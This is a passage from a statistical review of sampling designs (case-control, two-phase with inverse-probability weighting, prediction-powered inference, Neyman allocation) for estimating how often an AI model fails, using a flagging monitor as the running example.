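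Oatmeal protects most people but greatly raises the risk for those with a family history. A model with one overall effect for oatmeal gives an odds ratio of about 4 when fitted to the full population. When fitted to a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, it gives 0.44, so oatmeal appears to protect people.

Both figures are averages of two opposite effects. Logistic regression gives most weight to groups whose outcomes are hard to predict. In the full population, that means oatmeal eaters with a family history, since almost nobody else gets the disease. Oversampling cases raises the odds of disease in every group, so people without a family history count for much more. A different ratio of controls to cases would give another answer. The same could happen to the developer if long contexts made failures more likely in coding tasks and less likely in ordinary chat. Adding a term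 for the combination of context length and task type would solve the problem, but the developer has to know that the combination matters.

Weighting gives the full-population answer but increases the variance. Fithian and Hastie propose local case-control sampling to avoid much of that increase. The method starts with a pilot model that roughly estimates each output's failure probability, p̃. It keeps each failure with probability 1 − p̃ and each ordinary output with probability p̃, so surprising outcomes are the most likely to stay. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the remaining outputs and adds the pilot's coefficients to the fitted ones. With an accurate pilot, the developer's log would shrink to about 998 failures and 998 ordinary conversations, about 598 of each with long contexts.

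The method works because an output's chance of selection equals the influence it would have had on a fit to the full data. With a good pilot, the estimate therefore approaches the full-data answer even if the model is wrong. If the model is also right and the pilot comes from separate data, the variance is exactly twice that of the full-data estimate. Multiplying the selection probabilities by five roughly triples the sample and reduces the variance to 20 percent above that of the full-data estimate.

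A bad pilot can still bias the result. Shen, Chen and Yu (2020), in *Surprise sampling*, weight each selected point by the inverse of its selection probability, which makes the estimate valid even with a poor pilot. These weights can become extreme when some probabilities are tiny. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, therefore sort people into a few bands of predicted risk and give all the cases in a band one inclusion probability and all the controls another. Their method also estimates how well a risk score predicts the outcome, including its precision above a threshold, which a developer needs to know about a monitor. All three methods assume that every unit already has a label, so they don't help a developer label a log. They help one who has a fully labelled log and wants to add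 costly features or save computing time.

### How many controls to draw

The variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately the sum of one over each count in the table:

1/120 + 1/80 + 1/160 + 1/640 = 0.029.

The first two terms come from the failures and add up to 0.021. Extra controls can't reduce that part, so their value soon runs out:

| Controls per failure | 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of 6 |
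|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 to 9.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 to 8.4 |
| 5 | 4.3 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 8.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 to 8.0 |

For a feature about equally common in both groups, the variance with J controls per case is (J + 1)/(2J) times the variance with one control. This ratio is 0.625 for four controls, 0.6 for five and never less than 0.5. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* likewise puts the gain from a fifth control at only 4 percent.

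The rule can fail when a feature is rare. If a feature appears in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, 800 controls will include only about eight with the feature. The term 1/8 will then dominate the variance, so adding controls reduces it substantially. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) proposes keeping every case and choosing controls by a score designed to preserve rare features, instead of drawing more controls at random.

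Strict significance thresholds are another exception. *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* (Katki, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) shows this for genetic studies that test millions of variants. At a threshold of 5 in 100 million, a study that has a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect with one control per case has a 65 percent chance with four controls and an 84 percent chance with 50. A developer who searches thousands of words or internal model features for signs of failure is in a similar position.

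Collecting more failures is still the best way to improve precision. Wang simulated datasets that grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records while the expected number of cases rose only from 20 to 160. The squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, roughly in line with the eightfold rise in cases rather than the thousandfold rise in records. Copying existing cases, a common practice in machine learning, adds no information and can make estimates less precise. By Wang's formula, randomly copying cases so that each appears twice on average raises the variance of a weighted estimate by 25 percent.

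### Where the cases and controls come from

So far the 200 failures have been a random selection from all 1,000. In practice they would be failures that someone noticed, perhaps because the monitor flagged them. The monitor in the invented example catches 70 percent of failures. Suppose it catches 80 percent of those with long contexts and 55 percent of those with short ones. It would then catch 480 failures with long contexts and 220 with short ones, and comparing them with random controls would give an odds ratio of 8.7 instead of 6. This estimate is too high by a factor of 80/55, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce the error.

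King and Zeng describe the same mistake with liver cancer patients from a local hospital and controls from the general population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the controls in having sought care and found the right specialist. One remedy is to use controls who had the same test and turned out to be healthy. The developer could likewise use the monitor's false alarms as controls. If 5,000 of the 9,300 false alarms had long contexts, the odds ratio would be 1.9. This would validly measure how well context length separates real failures from false alarms among flagged conversations. It would help reviewers decide which flags to read first, but it wouldn't describe the log as a whole.

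Public incident reports are an even less reliable source of cases. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raw incident counts mix the frequency of harm with the scale of use and the tendency to report, and databases built from news stories favour dramatic events reported in English. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared one such database with mandatory reports from self-driving car companies in California. Agreement between the two sources on the phase that incidents had reached was barely better than chance (kappa 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

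Drawing controls from a different population than the failures can make a feature seem related to failure when it has no effect. Suppose context length doesn't affect failure, but the failures come from a coding product where half of all contexts are long, and the controls come from a chat product where a fifth are. The odds of a long context would be 1 among the failures and 0.25 among the controls, giving an odds ratio of 4. The developer should draw controls from the same product, period and type of user as the failures. More exactly, *Causal inference via propensity scores for case-control studies* (2026) requires that the selection of controls not depend on the feature under study once the analysis accounts for the other recorded features. The developer may therefore match controls to failures on product and week, but cannot then use the matched sample to learn how product or week affects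 failure.

Timing also matters in long conversations, because a conversation that fails at turn 20 was still ordinary at turn 5. Yin, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Risk Estimation for Rare Events in Longitudinal Data*, face the equivalent problem in a study of suicide risk among about 130,000 people. At each point in time, they keep every case and sample controls from the people who have not yet had the event. The same person can therefore appear several times, so they set the weights to make each person's expected total contribution equal. The approach should also work for turns within a conversation, though they didn't test it there.

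### Uses on AI failures

Researchers have so far made little use of formal case-control sampling on AI failures, but several have compared failures with successes. Studies of coding agents show why the choice of comparison matters. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones across every agent and benchmark tested. This doesn't show that long runs cause failure, because hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 runs and found that the relationship reversed after controlling for task difficulty.

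*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) tries to separate the effects of agent and task. One comparison controls for the agent but not task difficulty, and another controls for difficulty but not the agent. The paper also compares 12 apparently easy tasks that no agent solved with 25 similar tasks that every agent solved, across 90 features. This last comparison resembles a small case-control study, but at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, we would expect four or five of the 90 features to differ by chance.

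Ni and colleagues come closer to the epidemiological method. Human annotators labelled all 2,075 answers and found 134 with hallucinations (false or invented clinical content) and 273 with omissions. The team described each prompt by user background, topic, context and emotional tone. They paired failures with non-failures that had a similar predicted risk based on three of these elements, then compared the fourth. The comparison of contexts used 76 pairs for hallucinations and 135 for omissions. The prompts that led to failures were longer and harder to read. For omissions, they averaged 21.6 words, against 12.9 for the prompts without omissions. The team found no significant differences in user background, topic or tone.

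The result for topic is hard to accept as it stands, because omissions were much more common in answers about crisis and suicidality. The measures of context include the density of risk-related words, so matching on context may have removed much of the difference between topics. Ni and colleagues also name tone as a risk factor, but that finding comes from a separate predictive model, not from the matched pairs. A further analysis required very similar prompts, and only 61 of the 134 hallucinations and 66 of the 273 omissions had a close enough match to be included. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from specified elements, so the study is better evidence about what makes Llama 3.3 fail than about how often real users meet a failure.

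*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a much broader approach, with continuous surveillance of AI advice in medicine, finance and law. Its precedent is the research that linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the mechanism, including Doll and Hill's 1950 case-control study of 709 patients. Software would score each AI recommendation for accuracy and for agreement with professional guidelines. Low scores would be treated as exposures, much as doctors regard high blood pressure as a risk factor. A recommendation would count as a failure if an expert overrode it, or if an expert accepted it and a bad outcome followed.

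The evidence so far is a feasibility test with one ophthalmologist and three cases. The ophthalmologist agreed with eight of the nine scores, which Tempest-Walters reports as an intraclass correlation of 0.89, although 0.89 is just eight divided by nine. The test didn't examine whether low scores predict failures, and Tempest-Walters estimates that this would take at least 500 cases. Such a study couldn't be convincing until the design resolves a circularity. The software would adjust its scores in response to experts' overrides, so the scores could come to predict overrides even where the experts were wrong. Tempest-Walters recognises that this could entrench experts' biases and proposes to check the scores against real outcomes as well.

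## Two-phase sampling: screen everything, review a sample, reweight

Two-phase sampling measures the prevalence of failures directly, whereas a case-control study has to take it from another source. In the first phase, a quick check scores every unit. In the second, reviewers judge a random sample in which each unit's chance of selection depends on its score. The developer sets those chances, so weighting can correct the estimate for the unequal chances of selection.

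Psychiatric surveys still use this design, screening with a questionnaire and diagnosing by clinical interview. Baykoca, Benton and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Feasibility and acceptability of a two-phase survey* to look for mental disorders among adults with type 1 diabetes, because interviewing a large group would be inefficient and costly.

### Selecting, reviewing and weighting

The developer in the running example first has the monitor score all one million conversations. The scores must then stay fixed, because they determine each conversation's inclusion probability, the known chance that reviewers will read it. Flagged and unflagged conversations form two strata, groups that the developer samples at different rates. If the developer splits the 2,000 reviews equally, a random number generator picks 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones.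 Reviewers then give each selected conversation a reference label, ideally without knowing which stratum it came from.

Each reviewed conversation then gets an inverse-probability weight, which is one divided by its inclusion probability. The weight is the number of conversations in the log that the reviewed one represents.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found, on average | Failures they stand for |
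|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | 70.3 | 1,000 |

Reviewers can expect to find about 70 failures, compared with two in a simple random sample of the same size. Those 70 are 3.5 percent of the reviewed conversations, 35 times the true prevalence. The weights bring the estimate back to 1,000 failures in 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.1 percent.

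That figure is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, and hardly any of them gives an estimate close to it. In about 74 percent of samples, reviewers find no failures among the unflagged conversations, and the estimate is about 0.07 percent. In about 22 percent they find one, which stands for 990 failures and raises the estimate to about 0.17 percent. In the remaining 4 percent they find two or more, and the estimate is at least about 0.27 percent.

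The relative standard error is 55 percent, compared with 71 percent for a simple random sample of 2,000. The design's effective sample size is about 3,300, which is the number of reviews a simple random sample would need to be as precise. This gain is modest, even though reviewers find 35 times as many failures. About 98 percent of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged conversations, so an equal split is not the best use of the budget, as the next section explains.

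### Why the weights work

Let yᵢ be 1 if conversation i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, and let sᵢ be 1 if the random draw selects it and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over all N conversations in the log. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Only sᵢ is random, and its average value is πᵢ, so

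E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = p.

The proof makes no assumption about the monitor. A useless monitor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average.

The proof divides by πᵢ, so every conversation must have a nonzero chance of selection. Reviewing only flagged conversations violates this condition, so its estimate averages 0.07 percent no matter how many conversations the developer reviews.

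The proof holds even when some conversations have only a tiny chance of selection, but the estimate can then vary too much to be useful. Suppose the developer reviews 1,990 flagged conversations and ten unflagged ones, and each unflagged one has a weight of 99,000. In 99.7 percent of samples, the ten contain no failure and the estimate is about 0.07 percent. In about one sample in 330, they contain one failure and the estimate is nearly 10 percent, which keeps the average across all possible samples at exactly 0.1 percent.

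A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

p̂ = (Σ sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ sᵢ/πᵢ).

This is the ratio form, or Hájek estimator. In the example, the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000, so the two estimators agree. They differ when the sample size is random, for instance when software decides separately whether to select each conversation as it arrives. Suppose it selects 1,030 unflagged conversations instead of the expected 1,000. If the model failed in every conversation, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be 103 percent and the Hájek estimate 100 percent. The Hájek estimator has a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. For rare failures the choice matters little, because nearly all the error comes from chance variation in how many failures the sample contains. The Hájek form is convenient when N isn't known exactly.

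### What an unweighted sample measures

Without weights, the share of failures in a two-phase sample depends on how the developer divided the reviews between flagged and unflagged cases, so it doesn't estimate the model's failure rate. The raw share would average 0.4 percent with 100 flagged and 1,900 unflagged reviews, and 6.7 percent with those numbers reversed.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, found this problem in an existing set of 2,000 sentences in five languages, which had been used to test a dictionary that scores text for signs of grievance, such as threats or desperation. Half of the sentences had high dictionary scores. The other half was labelled "random", but all of those sentences scored close to zero, so they were a second selected stratum. Annotators marked at least slight signs of grievance in 457 of the 1,000 high-scoring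 sentences and 228 of the 1,000 low-scoring ones.

Pooling the two halves gives a rate of 34 percent. A set with nine high-scoring sentences for every low-scoring one would have given 43 percent, and the opposite mix would have given 25 percent. Tian and Rizoiu write that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity", so they drew a new random sample of 1,500 sentences before running the dictionary and found signs of grievance in 12.9 percent of them.

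Weighting could not have corrected the old set, because any weighted average of 45.7 and 22.8 percent lies between those two figures, and 12.9 percent is well below both. Sentences with middling scores had no chance of selection, but there is no obvious reason they would show less grievance than sentences with scores near zero. A difference in labelling or source text more likely explains the gap. The old annotators saw each sentence without the surrounding post, and about five in six of the sentences they marked had only slight or ambiguous signs of grievance.

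The 12.9 percent figure pools five languages. Tian and Rizoiu sampled 400 sentences each in English and Italian, 300 in French and 200 each in German and Dutch, and the overall rate weights the languages by those sample sizes instead of by their shares of the source text. The resulting error is limited because the rates for individual languages range only from 9.5 to 15.5 percent.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) labelled text from instruction files for AI agents. They drew roughly equal numbers of pieces from eight categories, the largest nearly 50 times the size of the smallest, and then weighted each category by its size. Their main estimate was 13.3 percent when they counted each distinct piece of text once, and 17.9 percent when they counted it once for every file containing it. The gap is within sampling error, but the two figures describe different populations,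 so a developer has to choose the target population before calculating any weights.

### Four estimators and their assumptions

Weighting is only one way to analyse two-phase data. Alonzo and Pepe compared it with the main alternatives.

The simplest estimate, called complete-case, is the share of failures among the reviewed conversations. It is right only if a conversation's chance of review is unrelated to whether it is a failure, and a design that picks out suspicious conversations breaks that condition.

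Imputation uses the reviewed conversations to fit a model m(x), which predicts the chance of failure from x, the score and any other recorded features. The estimate is the average prediction over the whole log. It is accurate if the model is accurate, including for the kinds of conversation that reviewers rarely saw. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 7 percent of flagged conversations are failures, but predicts 0.01 percent for unflagged ones when the true rate is 0.03 percent. The estimate is then 700 + 99 = 799 failures, or 0.08 percent of the log.

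Weighting needs correct inclusion probabilities but no model of failure. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + sᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/πᵢ ].

The estimate starts with the model's prediction for every conversation, then adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors that reviewers found. If the inclusion probabilities are right, sᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so the predictions cancel out and leave yᵢ. If the model is right, its errors average zero within each group of similar conversations, so the correction averages zero even if the weights are wrong. The estimate is therefore right on average, at least in large samples, if either the inclusion probabilities or the model is right.

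| Estimator | Condition for being right on average | Average estimate in the example, with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | Chance of review is unrelated to failure | 3.5% |
| Imputation | The model is right | 0.08% |
| Weighting | The inclusion probabilities are right | 0.1% |
| Doubly robust | Either the model or the probabilities are right | 0.1% |

Alonzo and Pepe preferred the doubly robust approach, which they call semiparametric efficient. They found it more robust than the alternatives, about as precise, and easy to use.

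Imputation and weighting also assume that verdicts are missing at random, meaning that, given the recorded score and features, whether a conversation gets a verdict doesn't depend on whether it is a failure. Selecting conversations with a random number generator guarantees this, as long as every selected conversation is reviewed. Surveys of people rarely have this guarantee. Baykoca and colleagues invited all 55 people who returned the questionnaire to an interview, but only 25 completed one, so the participants partly decided who got a verdict. A later section covers verdicts that are missing for reasons connected to the failure.

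A developer who controls the sampling already knows the inclusion probabilities, so the double protection adds little. The model may make the estimate more precise, but it can't make up for failures that reviewers never saw. In the 74 percent of samples with no unflagged failure, the correction cancels the 99 unflagged failures that the faulty model predicted, and the estimate returns to about 0.07 percent.

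### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same formula under another name. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, combines a model's predictions f(x) for a large set of units with human labels for a small random sample:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the second sum covers only the n labelled units. This is the doubly robust formula with the same inclusion probability, n/N, for every unit. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves in one line that it works with a biased predictor: the average prediction plus the average error equals the average outcome. The paper also gives a version with survey weights in both parts, for cases where the units with predictions are themselves an unequal sample.

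*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, a connection the original PPI paper mentioned briefly. Mozer also shows that PPI++, a later version that multiplies the predictions by a tuning factor λ, corresponds to the survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator.

The variance of the basic estimator is roughly the variance of the prediction errors, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), divided by n. Good predictions therefore reduce it a lot, but when failures are rare, crude predictions can increase it substantially. Suppose the developer draws a simple random sample of 2,000 conversations and uses the monitor's flag as the prediction, with 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged. Across all conversations, the flag is wrong in 9,600, nearly ten times the number of failures. The variance of its errors is 9.5 times the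 variance of the failures, so using the flag raises the relative standard error from 71 to 218 percent.

The tuning factor λ prevents this. Its best value here is 0.07, the covariance of outcome and prediction divided by the variance of the prediction. Each flag then counts as 7 percent of a failure, which matches the monitor's precision. But the developer would have to estimate λ from a sample with about two failures. About a quarter of such samples contain no flagged failure, and in those the estimated λ would be close to zero and the monitor would contribute almost nothing.

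Mozer also warns that using one correction for all groups can distort comparisons between them. Suppose a fix lowers the true failure rate from 0.10 to 0.05 percent, but a judge reports 0.20 percent for the old version and 0.07 percent for the new one. A single correction calculated from all the labels subtracts the same amount from both figures, so the apparent improvement is 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.05. More labels won't shrink this error, so the developer needs a separate correction for each version.

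### How much the estimator can gain on its own

With the best λ, adjusting a simple random sample by the flag reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between flag and failure. In the running example the correlation is

(0.0007 − 0.01 × 0.001) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.999) = 0.22,

where 0.0007 is the share of conversations that are both flagged and failures. The square of 0.22 is about 0.05, so the adjustment removes only about 5 percent of the variance. The 2,000 reviews become worth about 2,100.

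When flags and failures are both rare, the squared correlation is close to the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, here 0.7 × 0.07. This product is small mainly because the precision is low. Halving the variance at the same sensitivity would require a precision of about 71 percent, ten times the present level.

Published examples look better because their outcomes are more common and their predictions are closer to the truth. Glide's *Stratified data*, a tutorial for a software library, simulates an assistant that invents facts in 8.4 percent of conversations and a judge whose verdicts correlate with the truth at 0.60 to 0.65. The judge's verdicts alone give an estimate of 3.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 4.5 percent that misses the true rate. Combining them with 400 human labels gives an interval of 5.0 to 9.0 percent and an effective sample size of 603. With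 a correlation of 0.22, the same 400 labels would give an effective sample size of about 420.

Stratifying a sample without oversampling the suspicious stratum helps just as little. Reviewing 20 flagged and 1,980 unflagged conversations, in proportion to their numbers in the log, would also reduce the variance by about 5 percent. Reviewing 1,000 of each would reduce it by 39 percent. When failures are rare, a monitor is therefore much more useful for choosing which conversations to review than for adjusting the estimate afterwards.

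### Stratified and active versions

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) extend prediction-powered inference to unequal sampling in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They divide outputs into strata, calculate a separate correction and λ in each, and weight the results by stratum size. This helps when a judge is too lenient on one kind of output and too strict on another. They tested the method with ten strata based on the judge's scores. When the task was to rate whether source documents supported machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about as much precision as 600 human ratings alone.

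*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each unit an inclusion probability proportional to the expected error of its prediction. The estimator is again the doubly robust formula, and ordinary prediction-powered inference is the special case with equal probabilities. On data from opinion polls, the census and protein research, active inference needed fewer labels than a method without machine learning, in some cases 80 percent fewer or better.

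The danger is overconfidence. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling is

(1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² (1/πᵢ − 1),

so a unit with a large error and a tiny inclusion probability can dominate the total. A failure that the monitor confidently scores as harmless is exactly such a unit. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the problem on a poll about approval of a presidential candidate. They trained the predictor on little data, which made its uncertainty scores poor, and active sampling then did worse than uniform sampling.

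Their remedy is to mix the two:

πᵢ = (1 − ρ) × active probability + ρ × uniform probability.

They choose ρ to minimise the estimated variance, with a safety margin in case the error estimates are wrong. In large samples with good enough error estimates, the result is no worse than uniform or active sampling alone. The mixture also limits the weights. In the running example, uniform sampling gives each conversation a weight of 500, so with ρ = 0.5 no weight can exceed 1,000.

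*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also mixes in uniform sampling in its experiments, so that every unit has some chance of being picked. Its method picks units one at a time and updates the predictions after each label. The paper lists two common uncertainty scores for a predicted failure chance p: 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which its experiments use, and √(p(1 − p)). The choice matters when failures are rare, because under the first score an output with a 1 percent chance of failure is about 100 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 0.01 percent chance. Under the second score it is only about ten times as likely, which makes the weights less extreme.

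### Tests on language-model outputs

Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) measured how much each of these refinements helps. They used three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, plus human ratings of 19 question-answering systems. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare each estimate with the true average.

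For their baseline, they sorted outputs into ten groups by automatic score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. Without the score groups, the mean squared error on the preference data was 7 to 62 percent higher. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.00 to 5.27 percent, evidently because grouping and correction use much the same information. That figure assumes coefficients calculated from all the human labels, which no real evaluator would have. When they fitted the coefficients from the sampled labels, the correction made every preference estimate slightly worse.

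Active sampling also did less well against this baseline. The robust method of Li and colleagues, adapted to these datasets, beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems but beat the simple stratified average for only four. The original active method beat the stratified average for seven.

Two other results matter for release decisions. First, using early labels to decide where to sample next biased some estimates by up to 1.83 percentage points when all the labels in each group were pooled as if the sampling plan had been fixed from the start. Second, better estimates for individual systems didn't always help identify the best one. Sampling more heavily where the judge was uncertain reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than proportional sampling did (97.2 percent of trials versus 99.1 percent).

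Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and a plain stratified average, which is sensible for outcomes as common as theirs. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, proportional sampling would find about two failures in 2,000 reviews, the same as a simple random sample. A developer would need to sample suspicious conversations more heavily, and the weights would probably matter far more than they did in these tests. Few methods combine this kind of weighting with adaptive sampling. Most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

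### When two phases are worth the cost

So far we have assumed that screening is free. Shrout and Newman (1989), in *Design of Two-Phase Prevalence Surveys of Rare Disorders*, asked when a two-phase survey beats a single-phase survey in which everyone sampled gets the full diagnosis. The answer depends on the cost of screening relative to diagnosis, because money spent on screening can't be spent on diagnoses.

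The standard variance formulas show how this works for the monitor in the running example. Suppose the developer can choose how many conversations to screen and divides the reviews in the best possible way. The cost of reaching a given precision, compared with a simple random sample, is then:

| Cost of screening one conversation, as a share of one review | Total cost compared with a simple random sample |
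|---|---|
| Free | 39% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 29% | 100% |

Two-phase sampling is therefore cheaper when a review costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a screening. Automated monitors usually meet this condition easily. A screen that has a large language model read a long coding session several times may not, especially if a person could check the result quickly.

If screening a conversation costs one percent as much as reviewing it, screening a million conversations costs as much as 10,000 reviews, which is five times the developer's budget. If that budget had to cover both phases, the developer would do best to screen a random sample of about 18,000 conversations and review about 1,800 of them, including every flagged one. The relative standard error would be about 47 percent, compared with 71 percent if the developer spent the whole budget on reviewing randomly chosen conversations.

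## Dividing the review budget between suspected and unsuspected outputs

Splitting the 2,000 reviews equally gave the developer a relative standard error of 55 percent, and about 98 percent of the variance came from the unflagged conversations. Moving some reviews from flagged to unflagged conversations should therefore reduce the error, up to a point. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to calculate the best split.

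### Neyman allocation

Suppose stratum h holds Nₕ conversations and reviewers read nₕ of them. Let Sₕ be the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum, which is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) if its failure rate is pₕ. Apart from a small correction for sampling from a finite log, the variance of the estimated number of failures is

Σ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ.

One more review in stratum h lowers its term by Nₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). Under the equal split, an extra unflagged review lowers the variance about 46 times as much as an extra flagged one. At the best split, an extra review does equal good in either stratum, which means that NₕSₕ/nₕ is nearly the same in both. Each stratum's share of the budget is then proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

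nₕ ∝ NₕSₕ.

This split is called Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that a developer can also reach the best split one review at a time, by always choosing the stratum where the next review lowers the estimate's variance most.

In the running example, stratum size times standard deviation is about 2,550 for the flagged conversations and 17,230 for the unflagged ones. The flagged stratum therefore gets 13 percent of the budget, or 258 reviews, and the unflagged stratum gets the remaining 1,742.

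| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Failures found, on average | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 2 | 69% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 8 | 47% |
| 258 | 1,742 | 19 | 44% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 35 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 55% |
| 1,900 | 100 | 133 | 172% |

The best split has a relative standard error of 44 percent, compared with 71 percent for a simple random sample, so its variance is a little over 2.5 times smaller. However, it finds far fewer failures than the equal split. A team that judged its sampling by the number of failures found would choose the last row, which is much worse than random sampling. Any split with 100 to 500 flagged reviews has a relative standard error within three percentage points of the minimum.

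If a review takes more time or money in one stratum than another, the rule becomes nₕ ∝ NₕSₕ/√cₕ, where cₕ is the time or money needed per review in stratum h. If flagged conversations took four times as long to read as unflagged ones, the developer would halve the ratio of flagged to unflagged conversations reviewed.

Neyman allocation matters much less when failures are common. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test where it answered 80.5 percent of questions correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, 2.46 when they sampled groups in proportion to size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. The last two are so close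 because the standard deviation varies little at such error rates, from 0.4 in a group with 20 percent errors to 0.5 in one with 50 percent. In the running example, the standard deviation is about 15 times as large among flagged conversations as among unflagged ones.

### The failures the monitor misses

Suppose a better monitor still flags 10,000 conversations but catches 950 of the 1,000 failures. Neyman allocation now assigns 588 reviews to flagged conversations and 1,412 to unflagged ones. The relative standard error falls to 22 percent, and the variance is a tenth of what it is with random sampling.

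Reducing false alarms helps much less. Suppose the monitor still catches 700 failures but flags only 1,000 conversations, raising its precision from 7 to 70 percent. The relative standard error drops only from 44 to 40 percent, because the other 300 failures are still scattered among almost a million conversations.

Even if the developer knew exactly how many failures the flagged conversations contained, the reviewers would still have to estimate the rest by what amounts to random sampling. For rare failures, the variance can therefore be smaller than that of a simple random sample by a factor of at most about

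1/(1 − sensitivity).

No division of the budget between flagged and unflagged conversations can exceed this limit, which is 3.3 for a monitor that catches 70 percent of failures and 20 for one that catches 95 percent.

### The square-root rule

A single threshold discards much of the information in a monitor's scores. Suppose that 240 of the 300 missed failures are among 90,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, and the other 60 are among the 900,000 that scored lower. If these two groups are treated as separate strata, Neyman allocation gives a relative standard error of 33 percent instead of 44 percent.

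YouTube's design takes this further and gives every score its own sampling rate. Let a(s) be the share of the population with score s, b(s) the share of reviews spent on that score, and g(s) the failure rate there. When failures are rare, the variance is roughly proportional to

Σ g(s)a(s)²/b(s).

Liu shows that the minimum is at b(s) ∝ a(s)√g(s), so the rate of oversampling should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate. In the example, flagged conversations fail 231 times as often as unflagged ones, so reviewers should sample them at about 15 times the rate. If the goal is to estimate prevalence per view, a(s) is the share of views instead of the share of videos.

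Sampling in proportion to the failure rate itself gains nothing over random sampling. With b(s) = g(s)a(s)/p, where p is the overall prevalence, the sum above equals p, the same value that random sampling gives with b(s) = a(s). In the example, proportional oversampling would assign 1,400 reviews to flagged conversations and 600 to unflagged ones. Reviewers would find about 98 failures instead of two, yet the relative standard error would still be 71 percent.

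If the estimate uses the actual number of reviews at each score, the ideal review rate is proportional to √(g(1 − g)), which is Neyman's rule again. The two versions differ mainly where failure is likely. Under Neyman's rule, a group in which every output fails needs almost no reviews, because its measured failure rate hardly varies between samples. For the flagged conversations, the ratio changes only from 15.2 to 14.7.

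At YouTube, this design more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence intervals by over 30 percent, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would. Liu advises against using too many strata, since each needs enough failures to estimate its rate, and cites recommendations of five to ten. Broad strata also make it less likely that a video will change stratum when engineers retrain the classifier.

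### Wrong scores and defensive mixtures

The square-root rule requires the failure rate at each score, but a monitor's score is often not a true probability of failure. Engineers commonly train classifiers on data with extra failures, which inflates the scores just as case-control sampling inflates the intercept of a logistic regression. A monitor trained on equal numbers of failures and ordinary conversations would give the flagged group in the example a failure probability of about 99 percent and the unflagged group 23 percent. The square root of the ratio of these probabilities is only 2. The developer would read about 41 flagged conversations, with a relative standard error of 56 percent. Correcting the intercept would restore the right ratio.

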